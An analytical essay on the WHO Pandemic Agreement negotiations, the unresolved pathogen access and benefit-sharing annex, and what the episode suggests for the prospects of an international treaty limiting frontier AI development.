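# The WHO Pandemic Agreement negotiations as evidence about the prospects for an AI treaty

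## What was negotiated, and where it stands in December 2026

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a treaty on how states prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted it on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks that began during COVID-19. As of December 2026 it binds nobody, because governments cannot sign it until member states finish a missing annex. The case interests people who study the prospects for an AI treaty, meaning a binding agreement among states to limit or control AI development so as to prevent catastrophe, because nearly all the world's governments tried to write binding law against a kind of disaster they had just lived through. COVID-19 killed around seven million people, according to UN Geneva (2025). Writers on AI draw different lessons from the result.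 Peltz (2026), in *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*, reported that AI was the "hot-button worry" at the United Nations in September 2026 and that pandemics no longer dominated the conversation.

### How a WHO treaty is made

WHO's constitution gives the Assembly two ways to make binding law. Under Article 21, it can pass regulations, which bind every member state that does not reject them within a set period. The International Health Regulations, the standing rules on reporting and containing outbreaks, were adopted this way. Under Article 19, it can adopt treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join. The Pandemic Agreement is the second such treaty in WHO's history, as Habibi and Phelan explained in *Building the Ship while Sailing* (2025). The first, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, took nearly a decade.

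Member states negotiate an Article 19 treaty, and the Assembly adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Adoption settles the wording but creates no duty for anyone. In the resolution adopting the Pandemic Agreement, the Assembly stated that each state keeps its "sovereign prerogative" to consider the agreement under its own constitution (WHO, 2025). After adoption, a government signs to declare that it intends to join, then ratifies to give its formal consent to be bound. In many countries, ratification needs a vote in parliament. The Pandemic Agreement enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification, and then only for the states that have ratified.

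Under Article 31 of the Pandemic Agreement, governments can sign only after the Assembly has adopted both the agreement and its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). PABS is the planned system under which countries would share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and makers of vaccines, tests and drugs would share products or money in return. States cannot avoid the wait by acceding, the usual way to join a treaty without having signed it, because accession opens the day after the period for signature closes.

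Governments adopted the agreement's text in May 2025, but none had signed it as of December 2026. A story by Lambert (2026) for NPR, the American public broadcaster, is headlined *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* The treaty is in limbo, but the headline is wrong to call it signed.

### From the first proposal to adoption, 2021 to 2025

The idea gained political weight in March 2021, when leaders from every region joined the European Council in calling for a binding pandemic treaty. The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026) quotes their slogan, "no one is safe until everyone is safe". The panel, a group of experts that WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had set up in 2020 to review the response to COVID-19, recommended a treaty in its May 2021 report. The Assembly then met in special session from 29 November to 1 December 2021 and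 created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body (INB), open to all member states, to write one by the Assembly of May 2024.

The INB missed that date. The draft that WHO put before the Assembly covered the negotiations "up to Friday 24 May at 12:00", days before the meeting opened. Green marked passages with initial agreement, and yellow marked passages where positions had begun to converge. Passages where they had not were left uncoloured, and square brackets marked wording on which views diverged. Even the green passages were provisional, because the delegates had worked on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The Assembly gave them up to another year.

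The same Assembly finished a parallel negotiation. Member states "worked until the last hour", in the words of The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), and adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments created the formal category of a "pandemic emergency", on which the Pandemic Agreement relies, and took effect in September 2025. The states that could not agree on a new treaty in 2024 agreed in the same weeks to tighten an existing instrument, which counts against calling the whole episode a failure.

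Negotiators agreed on the main text at 01:57 on 16 April 2025 (WHO, 2025), after thirteen formal rounds and several all-night sessions. The United States had already left the talks.

The Assembly had expected to pass the text without a vote. Slovakia, whose prime minister Robert Fico opposed the agreement, asked for one in the committee where all member states debate before the full session. The committee voted by show of hands on 19 May 2025, with 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, the abstainers were Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks from the side of developing countries, reported that another 46 countries were absent and that approval required 83 votes, two-thirds of 124, because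 abstentions do not count. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

The vote was 124 to nothing, but more than a third of WHO's 194 members did not vote yes. Some of the absences probably mean little, since small delegations often miss committee sessions, and the applause in the hall suggests that delegates felt the result was nearly unanimous. But a yes vote also demanded little, because it committed no government to sign and the hardest question was still open.

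### The missing annex, 2025 to 2026

The Assembly gave that question to a new body, the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG), and asked for a finished annex by May 2026. The group first met on 9 and 10 July 2025, which left it about ten months. Habibi and Phelan, writing that August, noted that WHO members had needed more than four years to negotiate a framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines, even though it was not binding. But they also noted that negotiators had already settled some of the most contentious points in the main text, which gave the group something to build on.

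The negotiators missed their deadline, as the sceptics had predicted. The group's sixth meeting, in late March 2026, ended without an agreed text, and so did its resumed session. On 1 May 2026 member states agreed to ask the Assembly to extend the talks to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if they finished sooner (WHO, 2026). All member states backed the extension in committee later that month, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), written "from Geneva and from Brasília", urged heads of government to help complete the negotiations.

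In the autumn the issue reached the UN General Assembly, which had scheduled a high-level meeting on pandemics for 25 September 2026. Governments had prepared a non-binding political declaration for the meeting. In the July draft (United Nations, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*, 2026), they welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and looked forward to "a timely conclusion" of the talks on the annex. They did not reach consensus on the declaration. The US representative objected that the text contained "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and that it referred to an unfinished negotiation under an agreement that had itself failed to win international consensus (Fletcher, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, 2026).

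The General Assembly voted instead on 12 October. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) gives the result as 153 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. The margin is a poor guide to whether states will agree on the annex. The European Union had said the declaration fell short of its goals and insisted that any transfer of technology be voluntary, while India had warned that the declaration must not prejudge the annex talks. Yet neither India nor any EU member voted no or abstained, presumably because the declaration left their dispute unresolved.

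Most recently, on 13 November 2026, the negotiating states reaffirmed that they would finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they do, the Assembly must still set dates for signature, and sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it can enter into force. The tobacco convention, which needed only forty ratifications, entered into force 21 months after adoption.

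### What the parties would have to do

The treaty has 35 articles. Much of the text uses "shall", which marks a legal duty, but the strength of that duty depends on the surrounding words.

Article 4, on prevention, is typical. Each party must develop and carry out national plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks. The plans must cover a long and sensible list of subjects, including the spread of disease from animals to humans, early detection in communities, safe water, routine immunisation, and safety in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. But each party does this "taking into account its national circumstances", in accordance with its own law, and "subject to the availability of resources". The Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of states that have joined, can add non-binding guidelines. A government that runs a careless laboratory could violate the purpose of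 Article 4 for years before anyone could show that it had broken the article's terms.

Article 14 deals with the hoarding of vaccines by rich states during COVID-19, the grievance that drove many developing countries into the talks. In the text that WHO (2025) adopted, each party "shall consider setting aside a portion" of the vaccines, tests and treatments it buys in a pandemic for countries that are struggling to get them. A country that considered this and kept every dose would have complied. The article uses weaker wording for national stockpiles larger than a country needs, which parties "should avoid" rather than "shall avoid".

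Article 11, on technology transfer, shows how delegates arrived at such wording. Developing countries wanted the know-how to make vaccines themselves. Each party would have to promote the transfer of that know-how "as mutually agreed", and Habibi and Phelan describe how delegates fought over those words in the last hours of the talks. Some European states wanted to add "voluntary". Several countries of the global South feared that this would weaken their existing rights, such as the right under trade law to license a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Both sides accepted a compromise, a footnote that defines the phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without prejudice to other agreements.

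Some provisions are firmer. Article 9 requires each party to develop and carry out a policy on including access conditions in its contracts for publicly funded research and on publishing those conditions, though each party can adapt the policy to its circumstances and choose the conditions. The firmest provision is in Article 12, but it cannot take effect until the annex is adopted. Under it, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts to make 20 percent of their production available to WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

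The treaty has almost no means of enforcement. Parties report on themselves, subject to their own confidentiality laws, and there are no provisions for inspections. The Conference of the Parties is to set up a mechanism at its second meeting to help with implementation. This mechanism must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate, and they go to arbitration only if both agree in writing. After two years, any party can withdraw by giving a year's notice.

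The financing commitments are similarly qualified. Under Article 18, the parties would strengthen financing "to the extent feasible", and each would maintain or raise its own spending "as necessary" and subject to available resources. No party owes a stated sum. The treaty establishes a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, shared with the International Health Regulations, to analyse needs, track existing funds and attract voluntary contributions, but the mechanism has no assured income to distribute.

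Habibi and Phelan concede that negotiators watered down many provisions, but they still think the result could matter. They argue that soft commitments can be as influential as hard ones, and cite the tobacco convention, which is also tentatively worded and around which an active community of officials and campaigners has grown. They have a point, but tobacco is a favourable example, because a government that taxes cigarettes benefits whatever its neighbours do. Wording like "shall consider" is tested when shipping vaccines abroad in the middle of a pandemic means giving up something a government's own voters want.

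### The sovereignty campaign

The loudest public charge against the treaty was that it would hand control of national health policy to WHO, which was odd given how little the treaty would compel anyone to do. UN Geneva reported at the time of adoption that false claims to this effect had circulated online. In the familiar version, WHO officials could order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. Politicians took up the charge too. In August 2024, the Republican governors of 26 US states jointly declared that they would not comply with the treaty. *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (The Irish Times, 2025) quotes Fico as saying that it "violates the principle of sovereignty of the member states".

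The negotiators had answered the charge in the treaty itself. Article 22 rules out any reading that would give the WHO secretariat, or its Director-General, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. Under the same article, WHO may not require a party to take the measures people feared, such as banning or accepting travellers, imposing vaccination mandates or other medical measures, or implementing lockdowns. The treaty's first listed principle is the sovereign right of states to make their own laws.

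The claim is false with respect to lockdowns and mandates, but Article 22 does not settle a narrower objection about the gradual expansion of WHO's role. Italy told the UN meeting of September 2026 that it had supported neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the amended Health Regulations, because together they extend WHO's role beyond its constitutional mandate and so infringe national sovereignty. The duties elsewhere in the text are weak, however, which makes such an expansion hard to find. Article 22 also did not end the campaign. Fletcher reported that sixteen months after adoption, Tedros was still assuring governments that the agreements left their sovereignty intact.

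The campaign did not stop the treaty either. Slovakia forced a vote and lost it 124 to 0. But the sovereignty argument had large consequences in Washington.

### The US withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to take the United States out of WHO. He had first given notice of withdrawal in July 2020, but President Joe Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before it took effect. In the new order, Trump accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform, bowing to political pressure from member states and charging the United States too much. He also directed the Secretary of State to stop negotiating on the Pandemic Agreement and the amendments to the International Health Regulations, and declared that neither would bind the United States.

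This ended US participation about three months before the INB agreed its text. The US had been WHO's largest funder and is home to several of the companies whose vaccines the treaty is meant to distribute more widely. It had no delegation at the last rounds of negotiation and stayed away from the vote in May 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, sent the Assembly a video in which he called WHO bloated and "moribund".

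WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. The United States gave notice to the United Nations on 22 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in US membership fees unpaid.

The United States had to reject the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations separately, because they would bind any member that didn't object by the deadline. Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio formally rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, citing vague wording and the risk to American sovereignty. The United States didn't need to reject the treaty, which binds only states that choose to join.

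The loss of American funding, about a sixth of WHO's income, immediately contributed to a smaller budget. The secretariat had first proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027. On 20 May 2025, the day it adopted the treaty, the Assembly approved $4.2 billion, about a fifth less, and raised membership fees by 20 percent, as reported in WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Other donors were also cutting aid in the same months, and the rise in fees followed a plan that members had made in 2022. WHO will have less money than it had planned on to act as the treaty's secretariat, run its pathogen-sharing system and convene its supply network. Habibi and Phelan suspect that resources, more than law, may be the biggest obstacle to putting the agreement into practice.

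## The dispute over sharing pathogens and vaccines

The annex is about what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous virus. The country where an outbreak begins has the first samples and often the first genetic sequences. Companies need these to design vaccines, tests and drugs, and most of the leading companies are in a few richer countries. The country with the virus has to share them first, and the products come months later, when every government wants them.

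*As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) recounts how developing countries shared samples quickly during COVID-19 and then were last in line for vaccines and treatments. *The Pandemic Agreement* (2025), an explainer from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, reports that some experts believe this inequality cost millions of lives and prolonged the pandemic by giving new variants time to evolve. Governments acknowledged the grievance in the treaty's preamble, where they call themselves "deeply concerned" by the inequities. Developing countries concluded that they could not rely on goodwill in an emergency and now want the terms in writing before they share anything.

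Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement puts the rapid sharing of pathogens and the rapid, fair sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Most arguments since its adoption have been about what an equal footing requires.

### From detection to delivery

Negotiators agree on much of how the system would work. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes four steps on which views had converged by September 2026. A country that detects a suspicious pathogen would identify it and assess the risk, notify WHO, make the sample and the sequence available through authorised institutions, and attach a permanent identifying code to both.

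Delegates have not agreed whether any of this would be a legal duty or how fast it would have to happen. Many developed countries want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen. The European Union worries that a government might find a dangerous virus and not report it because nobody is ill yet. Other countries answer that their scientists may find new viruses in remote places where the viruses pose no immediate threat to people, and that notification should wait for a risk assessment.

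The sample would then enter a WHO-coordinated network of existing laboratories. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) gives the example of a national laboratory that analyses a new virus and sends it on to a specialised one. Before shipment, the two laboratories would need a binding agreement on what the recipient may do with the sample, how to handle it safely and whether the recipient may pass it on. The sequence would go into a database that WHO recognises. It would carry the sample's code, so anyone could later trace it to its country and laboratory of origin, but the code would not oblige users to pay or donate anything.

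A manufacturer would sign a contract with WHO and use the material to develop a product. If WHO declared a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer would hand over part of its output, and WHO would ensure that it went to countries according to public health risk and need. Under Article 12, all parts of the system must start at the same time, so no country would have to share viruses through the system before benefit-sharing began.

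### What manufacturers would owe

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to provide WHO with 20 percent of its real-time production (output as it is being made) of products for the pathogen in question. The only fixed minimum is a donation of 10 percent of that production. The manufacturer would reserve the rest for WHO to buy at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the manufacturer's "nature and capacity".

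Suppose a company makes 100 million doses of a vaccine in a month. It would have to donate at least 10 million. If it donated only that minimum, it would reach the target by reserving another 10 million for WHO to buy, and it could sell the remaining 80 million to anyone. If the company persuaded WHO that it could not spare that much, it could reserve fewer doses for WHO to buy, but it would still have to donate 10 million. This is why Third World Network complained that only the donation is guaranteed.

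Important terms are still missing. According to an analysis by the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, Indonesia has proposed defining an affordable price as the verified cost of production plus a capped margin. The proposal left the size of the cap blank. Negotiators also have not yet defined a "participating manufacturer". If companies can decline to participate, the 20 percent share may apply to only a small amount of production.

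The closest precedent is WHO's framework for influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that receive these viruses from WHO's laboratory network sign contracts and choose from a menu what to give in return. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, found that the contracts vary widely. Under the model contract, vaccine makers would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve at least another 10 percent, but these shares are negotiable. Many agreed to 10 percent in total, donating 8 percent and reserving 2 percent. Other companies promised fixed quantities, such as 250,000 diagnostic kits or 25 million syringes, and some research institutions promised only to consider contributing.

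Some of the contracts also contain broad clauses that excuse a company from its duties because of events beyond its control, and a few of these clauses list pandemic influenza as such an event. A company could then escape its obligations because of the emergency they were written for. Developing countries have good reason to want the wording fixed in advance. But negotiating the influenza contracts delayed the sharing of viruses, with consequences for public health, until WHO and its partners let laboratories ship samples while negotiations with the recipient continued.

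### What negotiators still dispute

Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, counted 450 brackets in the 17-page draft annex as it stood at the end of April 2026 (KEI, 2026). After the session that ended on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Several large disagreements remained.

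One dispute is over the contracts with manufacturers. More than 80 developing countries want these to spell out manufacturers' duties from the start, and they submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The alternative is an annex that sets minimum requirements and leaves WHO to negotiate with each company. When the Assembly extended the talks in May 2026, it told the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts", which, as Buder notes, makes a purely voluntary scheme harder to defend. The Assembly did not settle what the contracts should contain or when a user would have to sign one.

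Delegates also disagree about access to genetic sequences. Some want open databases that anyone can use anonymously. Others want users to register and accept terms, so that a country can see who is using its data. Scientists already use both approaches. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, a set of analyses from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes how Swiss-based researchers released a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers posted an Ebola sequence on the same platform with limits on its use. One compromise would let each country choose between open and registered databases. This might work poorly, because once one country has published a virus openly, companies have less reason to register for a neighbour's nearly identical sequence.

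The definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" determines which viruses the system covers. Negotiators have begun to agree on combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. But most developed countries want the definition to read "including" these two groups, which would leave room for others and so mean more viruses to share. Many developing countries want "comprised of", which would limit the definition to the two groups.

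Countries also disagree about outbreaks that are serious but fall short of a pandemic. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that governments should not have to share pathogens that could cause an international emergency unless they also receive benefits in such an emergency. The Geneva analysts had noted in June that the EU showed limited acceptance of this idea, and they saw a possible compromise there. On payments, some countries want users to pay only enough to cover the cost of running the system, while others want the amount to rise with the commercial value of the products.

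The widest disagreement is over who controls the material. Under the Africa Group's federated model, samples and raw data would stay with national or regional institutions. A company would have to accept a data access agreement with the institution and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's hybrid model would bring existing laboratories and databases, including open ones, under common international rules, with several routes to access. Its rules would be more centralised than the federated model's, but it would not put everything in one central store. Both plans include the WHO laboratory network, identifying codes and binding contracts of some kind. They differ mainly over whether the country of origin keeps control and how early a user takes on obligations.

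### The case for guarantees

About 100 low- and middle-income countries want mandatory benefit-sharing. Their two main blocs are the Africa Group, which has 47 members, and the Group for Equity, whose 33 members include Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and China. India and China make vaccines on a very large scale, so the dispute is not simply between countries with drug industries and countries without them.

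Their legal argument rests on Article 12, which puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits on an equal footing. In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue that the annex cannot bind states to share pathogens while letting the users of those pathogens decide whether to join. At the November session, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of the countries providing the material (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

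The blocs also want to avoid bargaining during a disaster. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, asked for benefits that do not depend on improvised negotiations when certainty is most needed. Indonesia's delegate rejected the complaint that this approach is too transactional, seeing "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

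This is a reasonable demand from countries that have already been let down once. But contracts with companies would not remove all the risk, because a government can stop a company from exporting. Article 12 requires only that the system operate "in a manner to facilitate" the manufacture and export of products, which is weak protection against a government that wants to keep vaccines at home.

### The case for flexibility

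The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the whole agreement was being "kept hostage" by an annex driven by ideology. The EU and other industrialised countries also argue that applying a full contract as soon as someone downloads a sequence could slow research and burden small firms most. Much research on pathogens never leads to a product, and a university laboratory or small company that downloads a sequence cannot know whether it will ever have anything to sell. They argue that the contract could also encourage users to get their material outside WHO's system, in which case the countries that supplied it would get less back.

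High-income states also want to keep sequence data open and preserve companies' incentive to invest. According to Morich and colleagues, these states favour voluntary, flexible commitments because rigid ones could damage scientific collaboration or put off investors. Companies already have limited commercial reason to develop products for a pandemic that may not come. The international drug industry has lobbied its home governments against using the influenza framework as the model for the new system, according to another South Centre paper (2025), which supports that model.

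Health Policy Watch has reported that the EU opposes the contracts developing countries want, but the EU's own model includes binding contracts. According to Buder, the EU resists blanket obligations that apply in full regardless of the user or purpose. That part of the dispute looks possible to settle, because an annex could impose light terms on researchers and heavier ones on companies once they have a product to sell, much as the influenza contracts require less of universities than of vaccine makers. It would be harder to agree on whether a company with a product could refuse the terms altogether.

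### How much leverage does access give?

The developing countries' plan depends on companies needing the samples and data badly enough to sign. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note for Knowledge Ecology International, argues that companies often won't need them that badly. COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to obtain, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside the planned system. A company with another source has little reason to promise WHO a fifth of its production. Love adds that tracking requirements would make it harder for scientists to pool data and may not work anyway. If an AI model trained on millions of viral sequences helps design a vaccine, nobody can show which country's sequence contributed to the design.

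Love would separate companies' obligations from their access to pathogens. Each party to the treaty would require a company to show a binding agreement with WHO before registering or selling a pandemic product in its territory, even if the company had not used material from the WHO system. The requirement would cover only products for the pathogen concerned. A company that got a sequence from another source would still need the agreement to sell in Europe, a market it could not replace.

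The weakness of this plan is that governments would have to enforce it during a pandemic by threatening to keep a vaccine from their own citizens. Love concedes that governments could ignore the obligations, as they could under any system, and says that the leverage depends on enough countries taking part. The largest markets would matter most, so the plan depends most on the EU, which has been among the most reluctant to accept rigid obligations on manufacturers.

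In November, Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, responded to the claim that manufacturers can get sequences anyway, though it did not name Knowledge Ecology International. Its delegate said that being able to find a sequence somewhere does not amount to "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" through a system that governments have agreed on, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return.

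Pakistan's point is strongest at the beginning of an outbreak, when one country may have the only samples and a few weeks' lead matters a great deal. It is weaker once the virus has spread and other countries have samples too. Alternative sources are also multiplying. By late April 2026, the United States had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health agreements under which countries would give it pathogen samples and data in return for aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute warns that such deals can undermine a multilateral system by creating ways around it. The deals also strengthen Love's case, since a company that got a sample through the US government would still need permission to sell its vaccine in other countries.

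### Why the question went into an annex

In April 2025, negotiators agreed on the outline of the system but not on its rules. The Geneva Graduate Institute says they left pathogen sharing unfinished because it was arguably the most technically and legally complex issue in the talks. Developing countries still secured the fixed share of production, which the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes as one of their key requests. Producer states avoided deciding which companies would owe it, on what terms and in exchange for what. Both sides could vote for the text without giving up their position on the part they cared about most.

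Treaty negotiators often postpone hard questions. In a framework convention, governments first agree on goals and institutions and leave detailed duties to later protocols or annexes, but the first treaty can usually enter into force in the meantime. Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until its annex is finished, a restriction that Morich and colleagues note is uncommon in international law. It protects developing countries, which might otherwise have joined a treaty whose promised vaccines never arrived. But it also means one unresolved dispute holds up the whole treaty, including the articles on prevention and research that have little to do with the exchange.

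Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the original talks, has defended settling for a less ambitious text by arguing that governments can build on it later. She has also warned that if the talks drag on, they will lose the diplomats and health experts who were there from the start (both points are quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)). If a pandemic starts before the annex is finished and the treaty is in force, governments will have only the Assembly's May 2025 request that they apply the relevant provisions voluntarily.

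## Three readings of the episode in the AI debate

Writers on AI treaties usually draw comparisons with older treaties, and few discuss the pandemic talks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the exit terms of eight treaty regimes, including those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer, but not the Pandemic Agreement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the conventions on nuclear safety, aviation and shipping, as well as WHO's tobacco convention. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) takes its "stark warning" from climate change, where states have struggled to act despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

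Two texts about AI draw lessons from the pandemic. A paper from Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, uses COVID-19 to show that a catastrophe doesn't always lead to binding rules, but it has only one sentence on the Pandemic Agreement. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the talks failed because governments never agreed what the treaty was for. Health-policy writers are more hopeful. They think states can still conclude a treaty without the United States, but nobody in the AI debate appears to have taken up this view.

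### A catastrophe that failed to produce rules

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, start from the view that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now. In their account, the United States sees no reason to use a treaty to constrain an industry it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would open its companies' confidential models to outsiders. They think a crisis could break the deadlock, and compare three earlier crises to see what determines whether one does.

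Their success story is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic coordination, turned an older body into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on tougher capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

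The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files for ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new cyber security centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

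COVID-19 is their example of failure. From the comparison Wilkinson and colleagues derive four conditions under which a crisis is likely to produce lasting rules:

- The harm falls on all the major powers alike, so that none of them can shift the blame or claim an advantage.
- Institutions able to deal with the problem already exist.
- Governments share an understanding of the facts.
- Somebody has recognised authority to take decisions quickly.

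COVID-19 was large and urgent enough to force cooperation but, in their judgement, did not meet these conditions. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another, and expert advice became a partisan matter. WHO was already weak and could not enforce anything. States competed for vaccines even though they all had an interest in controlling the disease everywhere.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare the institutions and tools for handling a crisis beforehand, because crises rarely create new ones. They recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties with agreed red lines, formal emergency duties for the government institutes that test AI models, hotlines between rival governments, and technical means of shutting a model down. Their precedent for a ready-made treaty is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which had existed in draft for years before enough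 governments were willing to adopt it. Some draft treaties for AI already exist, and *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda, suggests adapting two of them. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

In their one sentence on the Pandemic Agreement, they say that critical guidance in it is missing or non-binding. They cite *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025), a Chatham House comment that Clare Wenham, a scholar of global health policy, published the day after the agreement was adopted. Wenham conservatively put the cost of the negotiations at more than $200 million and thought the result fell far short of what governments had set out to do. The text avoided binding commitments on fair access to vaccines, financing and accountability.

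Wenham blamed national self-interest, geopolitical rivalry and fatigue after the crisis. When the talks began, COVID-19 was still spreading and governments seemed ready to cooperate. By 2025 many elected officials did not want to reopen the subject with voters eager to move on, and some governments had left the matter to their civil servants. Wenham thought that the sixty ratifications were far off and that the effort might become a "cautionary tale".

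Wilkinson and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that COVID-19 produced "little or no durable international architecture". It also led to the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. They could reply that the amendments fit their theory, because governments were tightening rules that already existed. The treaty's negotiators, by contrast, had to start from scratch, as Emmanuelle Cousin and Ricardo Matute, who both worked on the talks, point out in Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement*. The reply is a good one, and it makes the condition about existing institutions the best supported of the four. The evidence for the other three is thin. Only one of the three crises met all four conditions, so nobody can tell which were necessary.

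The pandemic talks also count against part of the paper's advice. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments could draft AI agreements now and defer "enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" to a later phase. The pandemic negotiators did something similar when they moved the rules on pathogen sharing into an annex, and that annex has held up the treaty ever since. Deferral can work if the treaty can enter into force before the deferred details are settled, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections for each country to settle with the International Atomic Energy Agency. An off-the-shelf AI treaty that didn't say who bears the costs would leave the hardest bargaining for the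 middle of an emergency.

### A treaty without an agreed purpose

Manheim, who says he watched the pandemic talks closely for five years, uses them to answer the common objection that nobody knows what an AI treaty's technical rules would be. He replies that governments can work out the rules as they negotiate if they share a clear goal. The pandemic negotiators had no such goal. Some wanted vaccine justice, and others wanted stronger public health systems, sturdier supply chains, money to deal with climate change or more attention to animal disease. Almost none of what ended up in the text had been agreed when leaders proposed the treaty in 2021. He calls the result a "mishmash" and the failure "one of vision".

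He contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war but did not know how, so they wrote a series of treaties that each addressed part of the problem, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and New START in 2010. Manheim thinks a treaty on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields) could develop in the same way, because its goal is just as easy to state: nobody builds superintelligence until they are sure it is safe.

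The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and that goal lends itself to firm wording. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines the institute's draft treaty, which would prohibit training an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require monitoring of training above 10<sup>22</sup>. A government could not comply with that ban just by considering it, which is all the Pandemic Agreement's article on setting vaccines aside for poorer countries requires.

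Participants in the talks confirm that governments wanted different things. According to Cousin and Matute, developing countries focused on pandemic response and sought enforceable commitments on technology transfer, local manufacturing and benefit-sharing. Richer countries cared more about prevention, especially surveillance for new diseases, and resisted binding duties that touched on intellectual property. But Cousin and Matute also describe obstacles that had little to do with goals. Delegates repeated fixed positions and bargained with the chairs rather than with each other, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza distracted senior politicians.

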